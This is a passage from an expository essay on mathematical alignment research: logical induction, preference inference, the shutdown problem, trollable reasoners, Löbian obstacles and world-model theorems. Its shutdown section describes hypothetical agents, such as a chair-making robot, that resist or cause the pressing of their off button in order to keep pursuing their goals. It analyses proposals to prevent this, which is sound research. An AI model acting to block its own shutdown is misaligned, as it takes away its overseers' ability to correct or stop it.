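The argument depends on the rule that a trader's orders change smoothly as prices change. Suppose a statement means "this statement's price today is below 50 cents". A trader that could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price would always win. At 49 cents the statement is true and the trader's share pays a dollar, while at 50 cents it is false and the trader keeps the 50 cents from the sale. If the trader's orders have to change smoothly from buying to selling, there is some price at which it does nothing, and the algorithm can choose that price.

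The exact fixed point may not be a fraction, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough. For each list, it checks every combination of true and false for the statements the firm trades. With 100 statements there are $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$.

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm. They call it "underspecified", because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions. They prove only that each day's calculation eventually ends. The criterion requires the traders to be fast, but not the reasoner that has to resist them. Allowing only traders that need at most about $n^2$ steps would give a faster reasoner that misses more patterns.

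### What follows from the criterion

In each proof, we assume that the prices lack some desirable property, describe a fast trader that would exploit this flaw, and conclude that a logical inductor's prices must have the property.

For example, the price of every statement has to settle down to a limit. Suppose that the price of some statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy a share whenever it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, gaining at least 20 cents each time. This simple strategy breaks two rules, and the full proof fixes both:

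- The trader can't switch abruptly at 40 and 60 cents. So it starts buying when the price falls below 45 cents and has a whole share by the time the price reaches 40. It starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. It now gains at least 10 cents per cycle.
- It must limit its risk. A careless trader might buy 10 shares and sell them, then buy 100, then 1,000, and its possible losses would grow along with its profits. So the trader never owns more than one share, and it can never be down more than 50 cents.

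The trader's worth then grows without limit in every world, so it exploits the prices. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor's prices, so they must converge.

Other requirements follow in the same way:

| Requirement | What a logical inductor's prices do | How a trader would profit otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence in the limit | They approach probabilities that obey logic | If A and B can't both be true, each costs 30 cents and "A or B" costs 50, it buys "A or B", sells the other two and keeps 10 cents |
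| Approximate coherence | If exactly one of several statements is true, their prices soon add up to about a dollar | If the prices add up to \$1.10, it sells one share of each and pays out a dollar |
| Learning patterns of theorems | The price of the $n$th theorem on a quickly generated list approaches a dollar by day $n$ | It buys a cheap theorem, waits for the proof and repeats |
| Non-dogmatism | They don't settle at 0 or 1 for a statement that logic leaves open | It buys one share below 50 cents, another below 25, another below 12.5 and so on, spending less than a dollar on an unlimited number of shares |

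The property in the third row lets a logical inductor price theorems accurately before its source of theorems produces them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but arithmetic can't prove this in general, and each run takes far longer than the last. We can prove the claim for any one input by running the program. For large enough $n$, a logical inductor prices "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" at nearly a dollar by day $n$, however long the run would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the next ones before he could check them.

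Logical inductors also learn frequencies, which the modified Demski prior didn't. A logical inductor's prices for the ten possible values of a very distant digit of pi add up to about a dollar, and if no fast method can predict the digits, each price is about 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues had to be careful about calibration, because a sensible reasoner can look badly calibrated. They imagine clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements, where the statements in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether the cluster's own distant digit of pi is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digit should give every statement 50%. If the fourth cluster comes out true, the reasoner has just given 50% to 1,000 true statements. In such cases the frequency of true statements swings forever, and the theorem guarantees only that the average price keeps returning close to that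 frequency. If the trader can find out how earlier statements turned out before the next one it bets on, the average error is guaranteed to shrink to zero.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

Someone who trusts her future judgement should defer to it. Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture 20% today. If we ask her how likely it is, supposing that next year she will be more than 95% sure of it, she should answer at least 95%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors come to do roughly this:

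$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

The left side is the reasoner's present estimate for $\phi$, supposing that it will later give $\phi$ a probability above $p$. The sign $\gtrsim$ means "at least, with an error that shrinks to zero". Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding trust in one's own proofs, so it matters that this trust is approximate.

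Trust in one's own future beliefs usually runs into paradoxes of self-reference. Take the statement "on day $n$, my price will be below 80 cents". A price below 80 cents makes it true, and any other price makes it false. A logical inductor's price for the statement approaches 80 cents and ends up so close that no fast trader can tell which side it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely it is that you will give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you became confident that the claim was true, you would have reason to doubt it, and vice versa, so your confidence would hover around 80%.

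The same smoothness keeps self-trust from becoming foolish. Suppose the statement is "my later price will be below 50 cents". Given that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, a logical inductor correctly assigns the statement a very low probability. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it assigns a probability of about 50%.

Logical inductors also learn to expect that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than, say, $2^n$ symbols, and they can learn this for any limit that a program can calculate. But they never become certain that arithmetic is consistent, because arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency. Gaifman's condition, the requirement that logical induction gives up, would require this certainty.

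These results are good evidence that the criterion captures part of what it means to reason well about mathematics. The algorithm wasn't designed around the ten requirements. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage had already stated formal requirements for this kind of reasoning, and Garrabrant and colleagues report that their solution meets them. They concede that people may disagree about how well it meets some of the requirements, since it often meets them only in the long run, with errors that may shrink very slowly.

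### What the criterion leaves open

The theorems are about the long run, so they guarantee almost nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change a logical inductor's prices on a finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. We could set every price to zero on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", and all the theorems would still hold.

A better algorithm can't fully remove this weakness. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every level below a dollar, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. We could then decide whether any given statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking whether its price is ever below one of these levels after the calculated day. If the statement is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If not, its price settles below a dollar, so we eventually find a price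 that is too low. But no program can decide which statements arithmetic can prove, so no program can calculate these days for a logical inductor.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A person with an hour to decide whether a bridge design is safe will work on the relevant calculations, whereas the algorithm spreads its computation over traders in every branch of mathematics. It also produces probabilities but no actions. Questions about what would follow from something impossible, which caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, remain what the paper calls "interesting but unclear".

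*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies another gap. Logical induction describes things that a reasoner with limited computing power can eventually do, but it sets no upper bounds on that reasoner's abilities and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a particular task needs. A theory with both would let researchers predict the results of some machine learning experiments instead of running them. This standard is demanding, but it fairly describes what someone who builds AI systems would want from a theory of limited reasoning.

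### From prices to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses rational choice. The usual theories assume that an agent knows every mathematical fact relevant to its decision. This assumption leads to contradictions when the agent's environment can contain a description of the agent, as in any game where the players predict each other.

"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" drops the assumption of logical omniscience and uses a requirement that resembles the logical induction criterion. A hypothesis recommends an action and predicts a reward. Roughly, a rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose predictions of high rewards hold up.

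We can apply this to an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day. One hypothesis is "take the ten, and you will get 10". The agent has to keep testing this hypothesis, even if a spurious argument against the ten looks convincing. It finds that it does get 10, so it has reason to go on taking the ten. The approach replaces the question that caused the trouble, "What would happen if I took the ten?", with a record of what happened when the agent took it.

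This approach shares some of the weaknesses of logical induction. It describes long-run behavior and gives little guidance on decisions an agent faces only once. Testing a hypothesis can also be a bad idea in itself, as in Demski and Garrabrant's example of the security guard whose occasional thefts lead him to the wrong conclusion.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about the strategies that several such agents can converge to when they interact. In game theory, folk theorems show that many outcomes can be stable when the same players meet repeatedly. The theory therefore narrows down how these agents might end up behaving, but not to a single outcome.

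Logical induction remains a standard reference for the original question. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, introduces it after discussing FairBot and its versions with limited proof searches. These programs check only whether they can find the proof they need within their search limit, so a program that finds strong evidence of cooperation but no proof acts as if it had found nothing. The paper offers logical induction as one answer to the question of how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements it hasn't settled.

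### Which confusions it removed

Logical induction resolves the conflict that started the search, which was that the laws of probability leave no room for uncertainty about a distant digit of pi. A logical inductor obeys those laws only in the limit. At any finite time, it can reasonably be less sure of the digit than of 1 + 1 = 2, because no fast trader could reliably profit from its uncertainty.

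Logical induction also gives a usable meaning to Soares and Fallenstein's phrase "logically impossible possibility". A plausible world can contradict arithmetic, as long as the rules for "and", "or" and "not" aren't enough to derive the contradiction from the theorems found so far. The deductive process rules out such worlds as it finds more theorems, so we can reason about them without pretending that they are really possible.

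Participants in the 2013 MIRI workshop tried to find the best starting probabilities. The logical induction criterion doesn't need an ideal starting point, since a logical inductor can begin with almost any prices and still satisfy every theorem. Someone who still wants one needs another reason, probably that they want good probabilities soon and not just eventually.

In their shorter account, Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a "partial solution". Nate Soares similarly writes that logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, but that this is "not a full answer" to how probabilistic reasoning about mathematical facts works.

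The example at the start of *Logical Induction* shows how much the criterion leaves open. The twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the conjecture and asked how much more confident they should be. A logical inductor would assign the conjecture a price before and after Zhang's proof, but the criterion allows any prices on those two days.

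## Using impossibility theorems to find which requirement to give up

To prove an impossibility theorem, researchers write each intuition about a topic as a precise condition and show that nothing can meet all the conditions. They then ask which one to drop. Logical induction, for example, drops Gaifman's condition because of an earlier impossibility theorem.

The proof doesn't settle that last question. One of the intuitions may be false, or true only in a weaker form than the stated condition. The condition may also fail to express the intuition properly. Sometimes the list of conditions leaves out an assumption that people rely on without noticing.

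### What behaviour and simplicity can't reveal

Kwa's example of a useful conflict, in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, involved theorems against inferring people's preferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove an especially strong theorem of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into two parts. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. A *planner* $p$ turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, written $\pi$, and looks for a pair that fits:

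$$p(R) = \pi$$

Without further assumptions, every reward function fits a person's behavior. For example, we can claim that a man hates money if we pair that reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces what he actually does. Earlier theorems assumed that people plan well, so an observer could remove much of the ambiguity by watching them in more environments. That doesn't help here, because the observer already knows everything the man would do. An AI that has to act on such a guess also runs a large risk, because whatever it does, some reward function makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

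The natural response is to prefer simpler explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They then describe three absurd explanations of someone's behaviour, which we can apply to the man who takes the stairs:

- He is perfectly rational, and his only wish is to do exactly what he does. Taking the stairs is worth 1 to him and taking the lift is worth 0.
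- He is perfectly anti-rational and always picks the worst action by his own standards. Taking the stairs is worth −1 to him and taking the lift is worth 0.
- He acts from fixed habit and values nothing.

For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function reproduces the man's behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three absurd pairs consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, and preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule them out. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also turns any sensible explanation into one with the opposite goal, and adds about one line of code.

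Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and people sometimes change their own after hearing an argument. The observer can't infer these judgements from the behaviour, so the explanation has to include them, which makes it longer. This seems plausible, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible explanation were among the shortest, its exact opposite would be just as short.

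The theorem depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that a few basic operations have short programs, which is true of ordinary languages. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

People often agree when they infer each other's preferences, even though the theorem applies to them too. They must therefore share assumptions, missing from the theorem's conditions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and say that nobody can deduce them from observation alone. Looking for a better measure of simplicity is therefore unlikely to work, but finding a small set of assumptions that people share might.

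Another option is to look at more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens would beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money, and call because she estimates from the cards that her chance of winning is above 50%. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because she estimates from his behaviour that her chance is below 50%. Both explanations predict the call, but her thinking is different in each. Using her brain to tell which is true would require knowing which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob, which is also a hard problem.

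### Agents that let people switch them off

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents with some "innocuous-seeming" properties will often interfere with the button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

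*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the first theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences don't depend on what other options are available, and that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The agent must also prefer a higher chance of something better, and plan backwards by working out what it would do at the last step before choosing the earlier ones. The last assumption is a technical one about gambles. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed will reliably prevent the pressing whenever it can. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause the pressing.

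Suppose a robot wants to make as many chairs as possible. It will make 10 if somebody presses its off button today and 100 if nobody does, so it tries to keep people from pressing the button. Its designers could try to make it indifferent by crediting it with 90 imaginary chairs when it is switched off. But if a delivery of wood then lets it make 101 chairs when left on, it will guard the button again, because being switched off still counts as only 100.

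The designers' trouble comes from an assumption called *completeness*. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or finds them exactly equal. If they are equal, any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it, so the robot would be neutral about the button only by coincidence.

Thornley's way out is to give up completeness. He proposes agents that have preferences between runs of the same length, where the length is the time until shutdown, but none between runs of different lengths. For the robot, this means:

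| Options | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|
| Short run with 10 chairs, or short run with 11 | 11 chairs |
| Long run with 100 chairs, or long run with 101 | 101 chairs |
| Short run with 10 chairs, or long run with 100 | neither |
| Short run with 10 chairs, or long run with 101 | neither |

A person who can't decide between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician may still be undecided if the salary for doctors rises slightly. If the two careers were exactly equal to her, the raise would settle the matter.

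The robot can still be competent, since it prefers more chairs when comparing runs of the same length. It also has a reason to leave the button alone. If protecting the button uses up the wood for one chair, the robot ends up with one chair fewer whether the run is short or long. This argument depends on interference leaving the robot with fewer chairs. If someone offers it extra wood to break the button, it gets more chairs in either case, and its preferences no longer give it a reason to refuse.

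Thornley proposes training agents to choose randomly between runs of different lengths, because random choice suggests that an agent prefers neither. But an exactly indifferent agent would also choose randomly, so trainers would need to improve one option slightly and check that the choices stay random.

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit an agent that has them. Suppose the robot has a long run with 101 chairs. It has no preference between this and a short run with 10, so it might accept a swap. It also has no preference between that short run and a long run with 100, so it might swap again, and it has lost a chair for nothing. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. But after the first swap, this rule would make it reliably keep the short run rather than take the long run with 100 chairs. It would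 then act like a robot that prefers to be switched off, which Thornley wanted to avoid.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the task as giving one AI two goals, one to follow if nobody presses the button and another if somebody does. The difficulty is that an AI pursuing the first goal has a reason to stop anyone from switching it to the second, even if it doesn't value its own survival. The piece came out of a discussion with Sami Petersen, whose *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* is meant to complement Thornley's approach.

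*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as part of an *assistance game*, in which an AI tries to serve a person. It requires that whenever the person wants the AI to shut down, the AI has a better option than blocking the shutdown. The "non-Archimedean" utilities in the title are values so far apart that no amount of the lesser makes up for a loss of the greater.

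*Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines whether Thornley's argument supports the much stronger claim that the difficulty will be catastrophic. The theorem restated there predicts whether an agent will try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, but not how much harm it will do. An agent that only slightly prefers to keep running will act to keep the button from being pressed if it gives up nothing by doing so. The harm it would cause depends on how strong its preference is and what it has the power to do.

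### Misleading a mathematician with true theorems

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski studies a reasoner whose opinions about mathematics meet four conditions:

- A program can calculate its probabilities.
- The probabilities respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
- No theorem has probability 0.
- When the reasoner sees a proof, it updates by Bayes' theorem.

Demski proves that someone he calls a troll can drive such a reasoner's confidence in many statements as high or as low as they like, using only correct proofs. For some statements that arithmetic can't settle, the troll can do this forever.

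The simplest version of the proof is mainly due to Garrabrant. Suppose the troll wants to lower the probability of a statement $x$. It looks for a theorem $t$ that the reasoner doubts, given $x$:

$$P(t \mid x) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Some provable statement must have a probability of at most 1/2 given $x$. Otherwise every provable statement would have a probability above 1/2, and every refutable one would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is provable. A program could then separate provable statements from refutable ones by calculating these probabilities, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

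Since $t$ is a theorem, "if $x$, then $t$" is also a theorem, so the troll proves that and shows it to the reasoner. The proof rules out the cases where $x$ is true and $t$ is false, but none of the cases where $x$ is false. The odds on $x$ fall by at least half:

$$\frac{P(x \text{ and } t)}{P(\text{not } x)} \le \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{P(x)}{P(\text{not } x)}$$

For example, suppose the reasoner gives 25% to "$x$ and $t$", 25% to "$x$ and not $t$" and 50% to "not $x$". The proof rules out "$x$ and not $t$", so the probability of $x$ falls from 50% to 25/75, or 33%. A second proof of the same kind lowers it to 20%, and after ten it is about 0.1%. To raise the probability, the troll does the same with "not $x$".

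Something similar happens to real mathematicians. The axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory, implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can take a ball apart into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this may make someone less confident in the axiom.

Demski is less worried about trolls than about reasoners who mislead themselves. A reasoner who decides which theorems to prove next could accidentally pick a misleading sequence. The troll can also make the reasoner badly wrong about a statement that the reasoner will later prove or refute, so the problem isn't limited to statements that nobody can ever settle.

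His own version of the theorem also requires that the reasoner would have approved in advance of the way it changes its mind about mathematics. He therefore had the reasoner update on the fact that a statement is provable, instead of on the statement itself, and used a logic called GLS, in which whatever is provable is true. Garrabrant's simpler version shows that these choices didn't cause the problem. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* adds that the troll doesn't have to find proofs that halve the odds, so a troll with less computing power can use proofs that each have a smaller effect.

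Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the reasoner was ignoring where its information came from. If a person shows us balls from a pit, what we conclude about the colours depends on whether they picked the balls at random. Demski couldn't find a good way to model this at the time, but Sam Eisenstat later did, and *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents his solution.

Eisenstat starts with Demski's process of picking random statements, but checks only for contradictions that follow from the rules for "and", "or" and "not". In Demski's version, the order of the picks had no meaning. Eisenstat treats it as the order in which the reasoner receives true statements. When the reasoner sees a proof of "if $x$, then $t$", it updates on the fact that this was, say, the seventh statement it received.

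The troll now has much less power. As long as the announcements haven't settled $x$, the next one could be $x$ itself or its negation, so

$$\mu(x) \le P(x) \le 1 - \mu(\text{not } x)$$

If $\mu(x)$ is 1% and $\mu(\text{not } x)$ is 0.5%, the probability of $x$ stays between 1% and 99.5% whatever the troll proves. The probabilities also converge, and their limits depend on which statements the reasoner eventually sees but not on their order. If it eventually sees every theorem, those limits are logically consistent.

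Participants in the discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* found two weaknesses. The first is that the lower limit on a statement's probability is tiny for most statements. The chances $\mu$ add up to 1, so at most 100 statements can have a chance of 1% or more, and the limit for all the others is below 1%. The second is that a troll could therefore still move the probabilities of these other statements up and down over almost the whole range for a time, though not forever.

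The other weakness is that the reasoner assumes that announcements come from a fixed random process, even after a long series of suspiciously one-sided proofs. One participant called the escape "a bit cheaty" for this reason. The reasoner expects the announcements to go back to normal and doesn't detect the troll. Eisenstat's result is still useful, because it shows that computable probabilities and Bayes' theorem are compatible with resisting trolls. The mistake was in how the conditions described what a reasoner learns from a proof. Logical inductors avoid the impossibility theorem by not updating exactly as Bayes' theorem requires.

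### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A machine may be able to build an improved version of itself, which builds another, and so on. *Tiling Agents* calls this an agent "tiling" itself, and asks how the original can trust that its successors will keep similar goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the question in 2013 for agents that rely on proofs. The conditions are roughly these:

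- The agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe.
- It can approve a successor without checking each action the successor will take.
- The successor uses the same system of logic, so it can prove as much as the agent can.

The successor also acts only on proofs. To approve it, the agent has to infer "this action is safe" from "my successor will have proved that this action is safe", for actions it hasn't examined. But by Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that step only for statements it can already prove. It would then have to check the successor's actions one by one, which the second condition was supposed to avoid. The agent can't add "whatever I can prove is true" to its axioms, because it could then prove everything, including that dangerous actions are safe.

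Theorists call this the *Löbian obstacle*. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that it arises even if the machine's code never changes, because the machine can't confirm that its own reasoning is sound.

The simplest response is to give up the third condition. Suppose a level 1 agent uses arithmetic plus the axiom that whatever arithmetic proves is true. A level 2 agent also assumes that whatever a level 1 agent proves is true, and so on. A level 3 agent can then approve a level 2 successor, which can approve a level 1 successor. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and the series eventually runs out. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that each produce an endless series of agents, in which every agent can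 justify the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. So the conflict doesn't rule out an endless chain of trust, though avoiding it takes special systems of logic.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) looks for the assumptions that produce Löb's theorem itself. Besides statements that refer to themselves, there are three:

- An agent that knows "if A, then B" and knows A also knows B.
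- An agent that knows A knows that it knows A.
- An agent knows everything that its logic can prove.

Most models of agency in philosophy, game theory and computer science use a logic of knowledge or belief that includes assumptions like these. "Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents" shows that several of the standard logics become inconsistent if the agent can reason about itself, and presents two replacements. This analysis is valuable because few people would have suspected that the three assumptions are incompatible with self-reference.

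Others think the first condition was the mistake. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that AI succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. An agent that wants to prove something about the world has to assume probabilities for what it will observe and how reliable its memory is, so the proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is a strong argument against requiring proof, but it doesn't explain how a statistical agent should trust its successor.

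Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up that question in *Understanding Trust*. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents can trust their successors. They sketch basic results about this trust for agents that maximize expected utility. Logical inductors were already known to have a related property, in that they roughly trust their own later beliefs. In both cases, the reasoner gives up certainty but can keep its strength, which suggests that certainty is the requirement to give up.

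In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a commenter doubts whether researchers need to deal with the obstacle. The commenter agrees that it matters for an AI that keeps redesigning itself until it is superintelligent, but suggests that an AI could also become very powerful while part of its learning algorithm stays fixed, and that it might be easier to show that such an AI has the properties we want. This approach gives up the requirement that an agent be able to replace every part of itself.

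### Proving that something is necessary

Some theorems instead prove that anything with a certain ability must also have some other property. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to an old dispute in AI. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from acting and reacting without an internal representation. Others think that flexible behaviour needs a *world model*, which here means an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another.

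The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the whole state and eventually get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent accepts goals such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and the *depth* of a goal is its number of steps. The theorem also assumes that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 10% and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

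Richens and colleagues show how to extract a world model from such an agent by offering it bets. Suppose that some action works with an unknown probability $p$, and the agent has to try it 100 times. It can choose between two goals, "it works at most $r$ times" and "it works more than $r$ times", and its behaviour reveals which it has chosen. If $p$ is 30%, a good agent chooses "more than 10" over "at most 10", and "at most 50" over "more than 50". It switches when $r$ is about 30, so an observer who tries every value of $r$ learns that $p$ is about 30%. For imperfect agents, the error in the estimate $\hat{p}$ satisfies

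$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.5$, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | Agent with $\delta$ = 10% | Agent with $\delta$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.032 |

Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate world model if it can handle long enough goals. The bound on the model's error is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.001, depth 51 and $\delta$ = 10% allow an error of about 0.007, several times $p$. An agent can therefore be good at most tasks without knowing much about things that almost never happen.

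A second theorem shows that an agent that cares only about the next step needs no world model. To reach a goal in one move, it only has to know which action is most likely to work. It would choose the same action whether its two options worked 90% and 20% of the time or 30% and 10%.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but a robot would face a much larger environment.

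In the theorem, an agent "contains" a world model only in the weak sense that its behaviour determines the probabilities, so that someone could work them out. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan, or establish what the agent knows. The theorem is therefore compatible with Brooks's view that an agent needs no separate component that represents the world.

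A sceptic could also object that the assumption already contains the conclusion, because an agent that bets well on whether an event will happen more than 30 times in 100 is nearly answering a question about the event's probability. Richens and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that many other sets would probably work. That makes the assumption less demanding, but the theorem doesn't cover an agent that is excellent at ordinary tasks and hopeless at these bets.

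The assumption that the agent sees everything is a clearer limitation, and a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), aims to remove it. The definition of "world model" matters too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and the theorem doesn't show that a capable agent needs any of those.

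### When a theorem clarifies

A valid proof can still teach us little if it defines one of its terms wrongly. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues explain that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible always responds to the same state in the same way. The theorem's definition of a model includes any such fixed set of responses, which is too weak to make the claim interesting. Under this definition, a guard who keeps a door shut by leaning on it whatever happens has a model of the building.

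The theorem about world models is more informative because its definition excludes the guard. We can't infer from his behaviour how likely anything is, and he can't pursue other goals when asked. A Breaker could test other theorems in the same way.

It also matters whether anyone believed the conditions. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski writes that he had hoped to provide a solution, so he added assumptions he thought might be sufficient, if not necessary. A conflict that depended on those extra assumptions would only have shown that he had chosen them badly. But Garrabrant's proof drops them and reaches much the same conclusion, so we can learn something about updating on proofs from the trolling theorem.

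Proposed ways around a theorem need the same scrutiny. Armstrong and Mindermann report that people tried to avoid their theorem by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rules out the three absurd explanations, but not a mixture that uses fixed habit in some situations and a made-up reward in others. They add that most such suggestions came from a wish to get around the theorem, not from a principled understanding of planning or reward. Thornley's proposal has better support, because people sometimes lack preferences in the way he describes, and because the designers already wanted an agent that is neutral about its own shutdown.

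## Choosing between an informal framework and a mathematical formalism

Deconfusion can produce useful informal frameworks as well as theorems. The story of Alexei and Emmy in *Embedded Agency* is an informal framework, a set of distinctions stated in words that organizes a topic without defining it mathematically. Rob Bensinger of MIRI describes the essay as covering more or less the same questions as MIRI's earlier research agenda, plus the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working at cross purposes. Its main contribution was therefore to organize the problems. Readers can use the story to ask which of the two characters a model of an agent describes. For example, the agent in the five-and-ten problem is like Emmy, but it becomes like Alexei if its code is hidden from it.

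*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, gives people a way to ask whether a trained program is itself optimizing for something. But two readers can accept its definition of an optimizer and still disagree about whether a particular neural network meets it.

Words can also change meaning as people pass them on. One short discussion contained three meanings of "goal-directed". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had used the term informally when he argued that AI systems without goals might avoid many of the expected dangers. Intuitively, he thought that a system that looks up its actions in a table isn't goal-directed. When Shimi proposed a measure of goal-directedness that considers only behaviour, a commenter pointed out that it departed from Shah's idea. The commenter preferred to call every AI agent goal-directed, since people build them to pursue goals.

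### A table of choices

Cartesian frames make one of the questions in *Embedded Agency* precise, which is where to draw the line between an agent and its world. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds as

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

$A$ is the set of things the agent can do, $E$ is the set of states its environment can be in, and the dot combines one of each into the world that results. A small frame is just a table. In their example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and the entries are numbers for how much she likes each outcome:

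| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She then discovers a country road that is fast and pretty in any weather, which adds a row of 6s. To relate the two tables, Garrabrant and his co-authors use a *morphism*, a pair of functions. One function, $g$, sends each option in the old table to an option in the new one. The other, $h$, sends each state of the environment in the new table back to a state in the old one. For every old option $a$ and every new state $f$, they must satisfy

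$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

where $\star$ is the new table's way of combining options and states. If $g$ and $h$ match roads and weather by name, this holds. For example, the seaside road in the rain is worth 1 in both tables. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the country road would have to correspond to an old road that is worth 6 in some weather, and there isn't one. The driver with the extra road can do everything the other driver can, but not vice versa.

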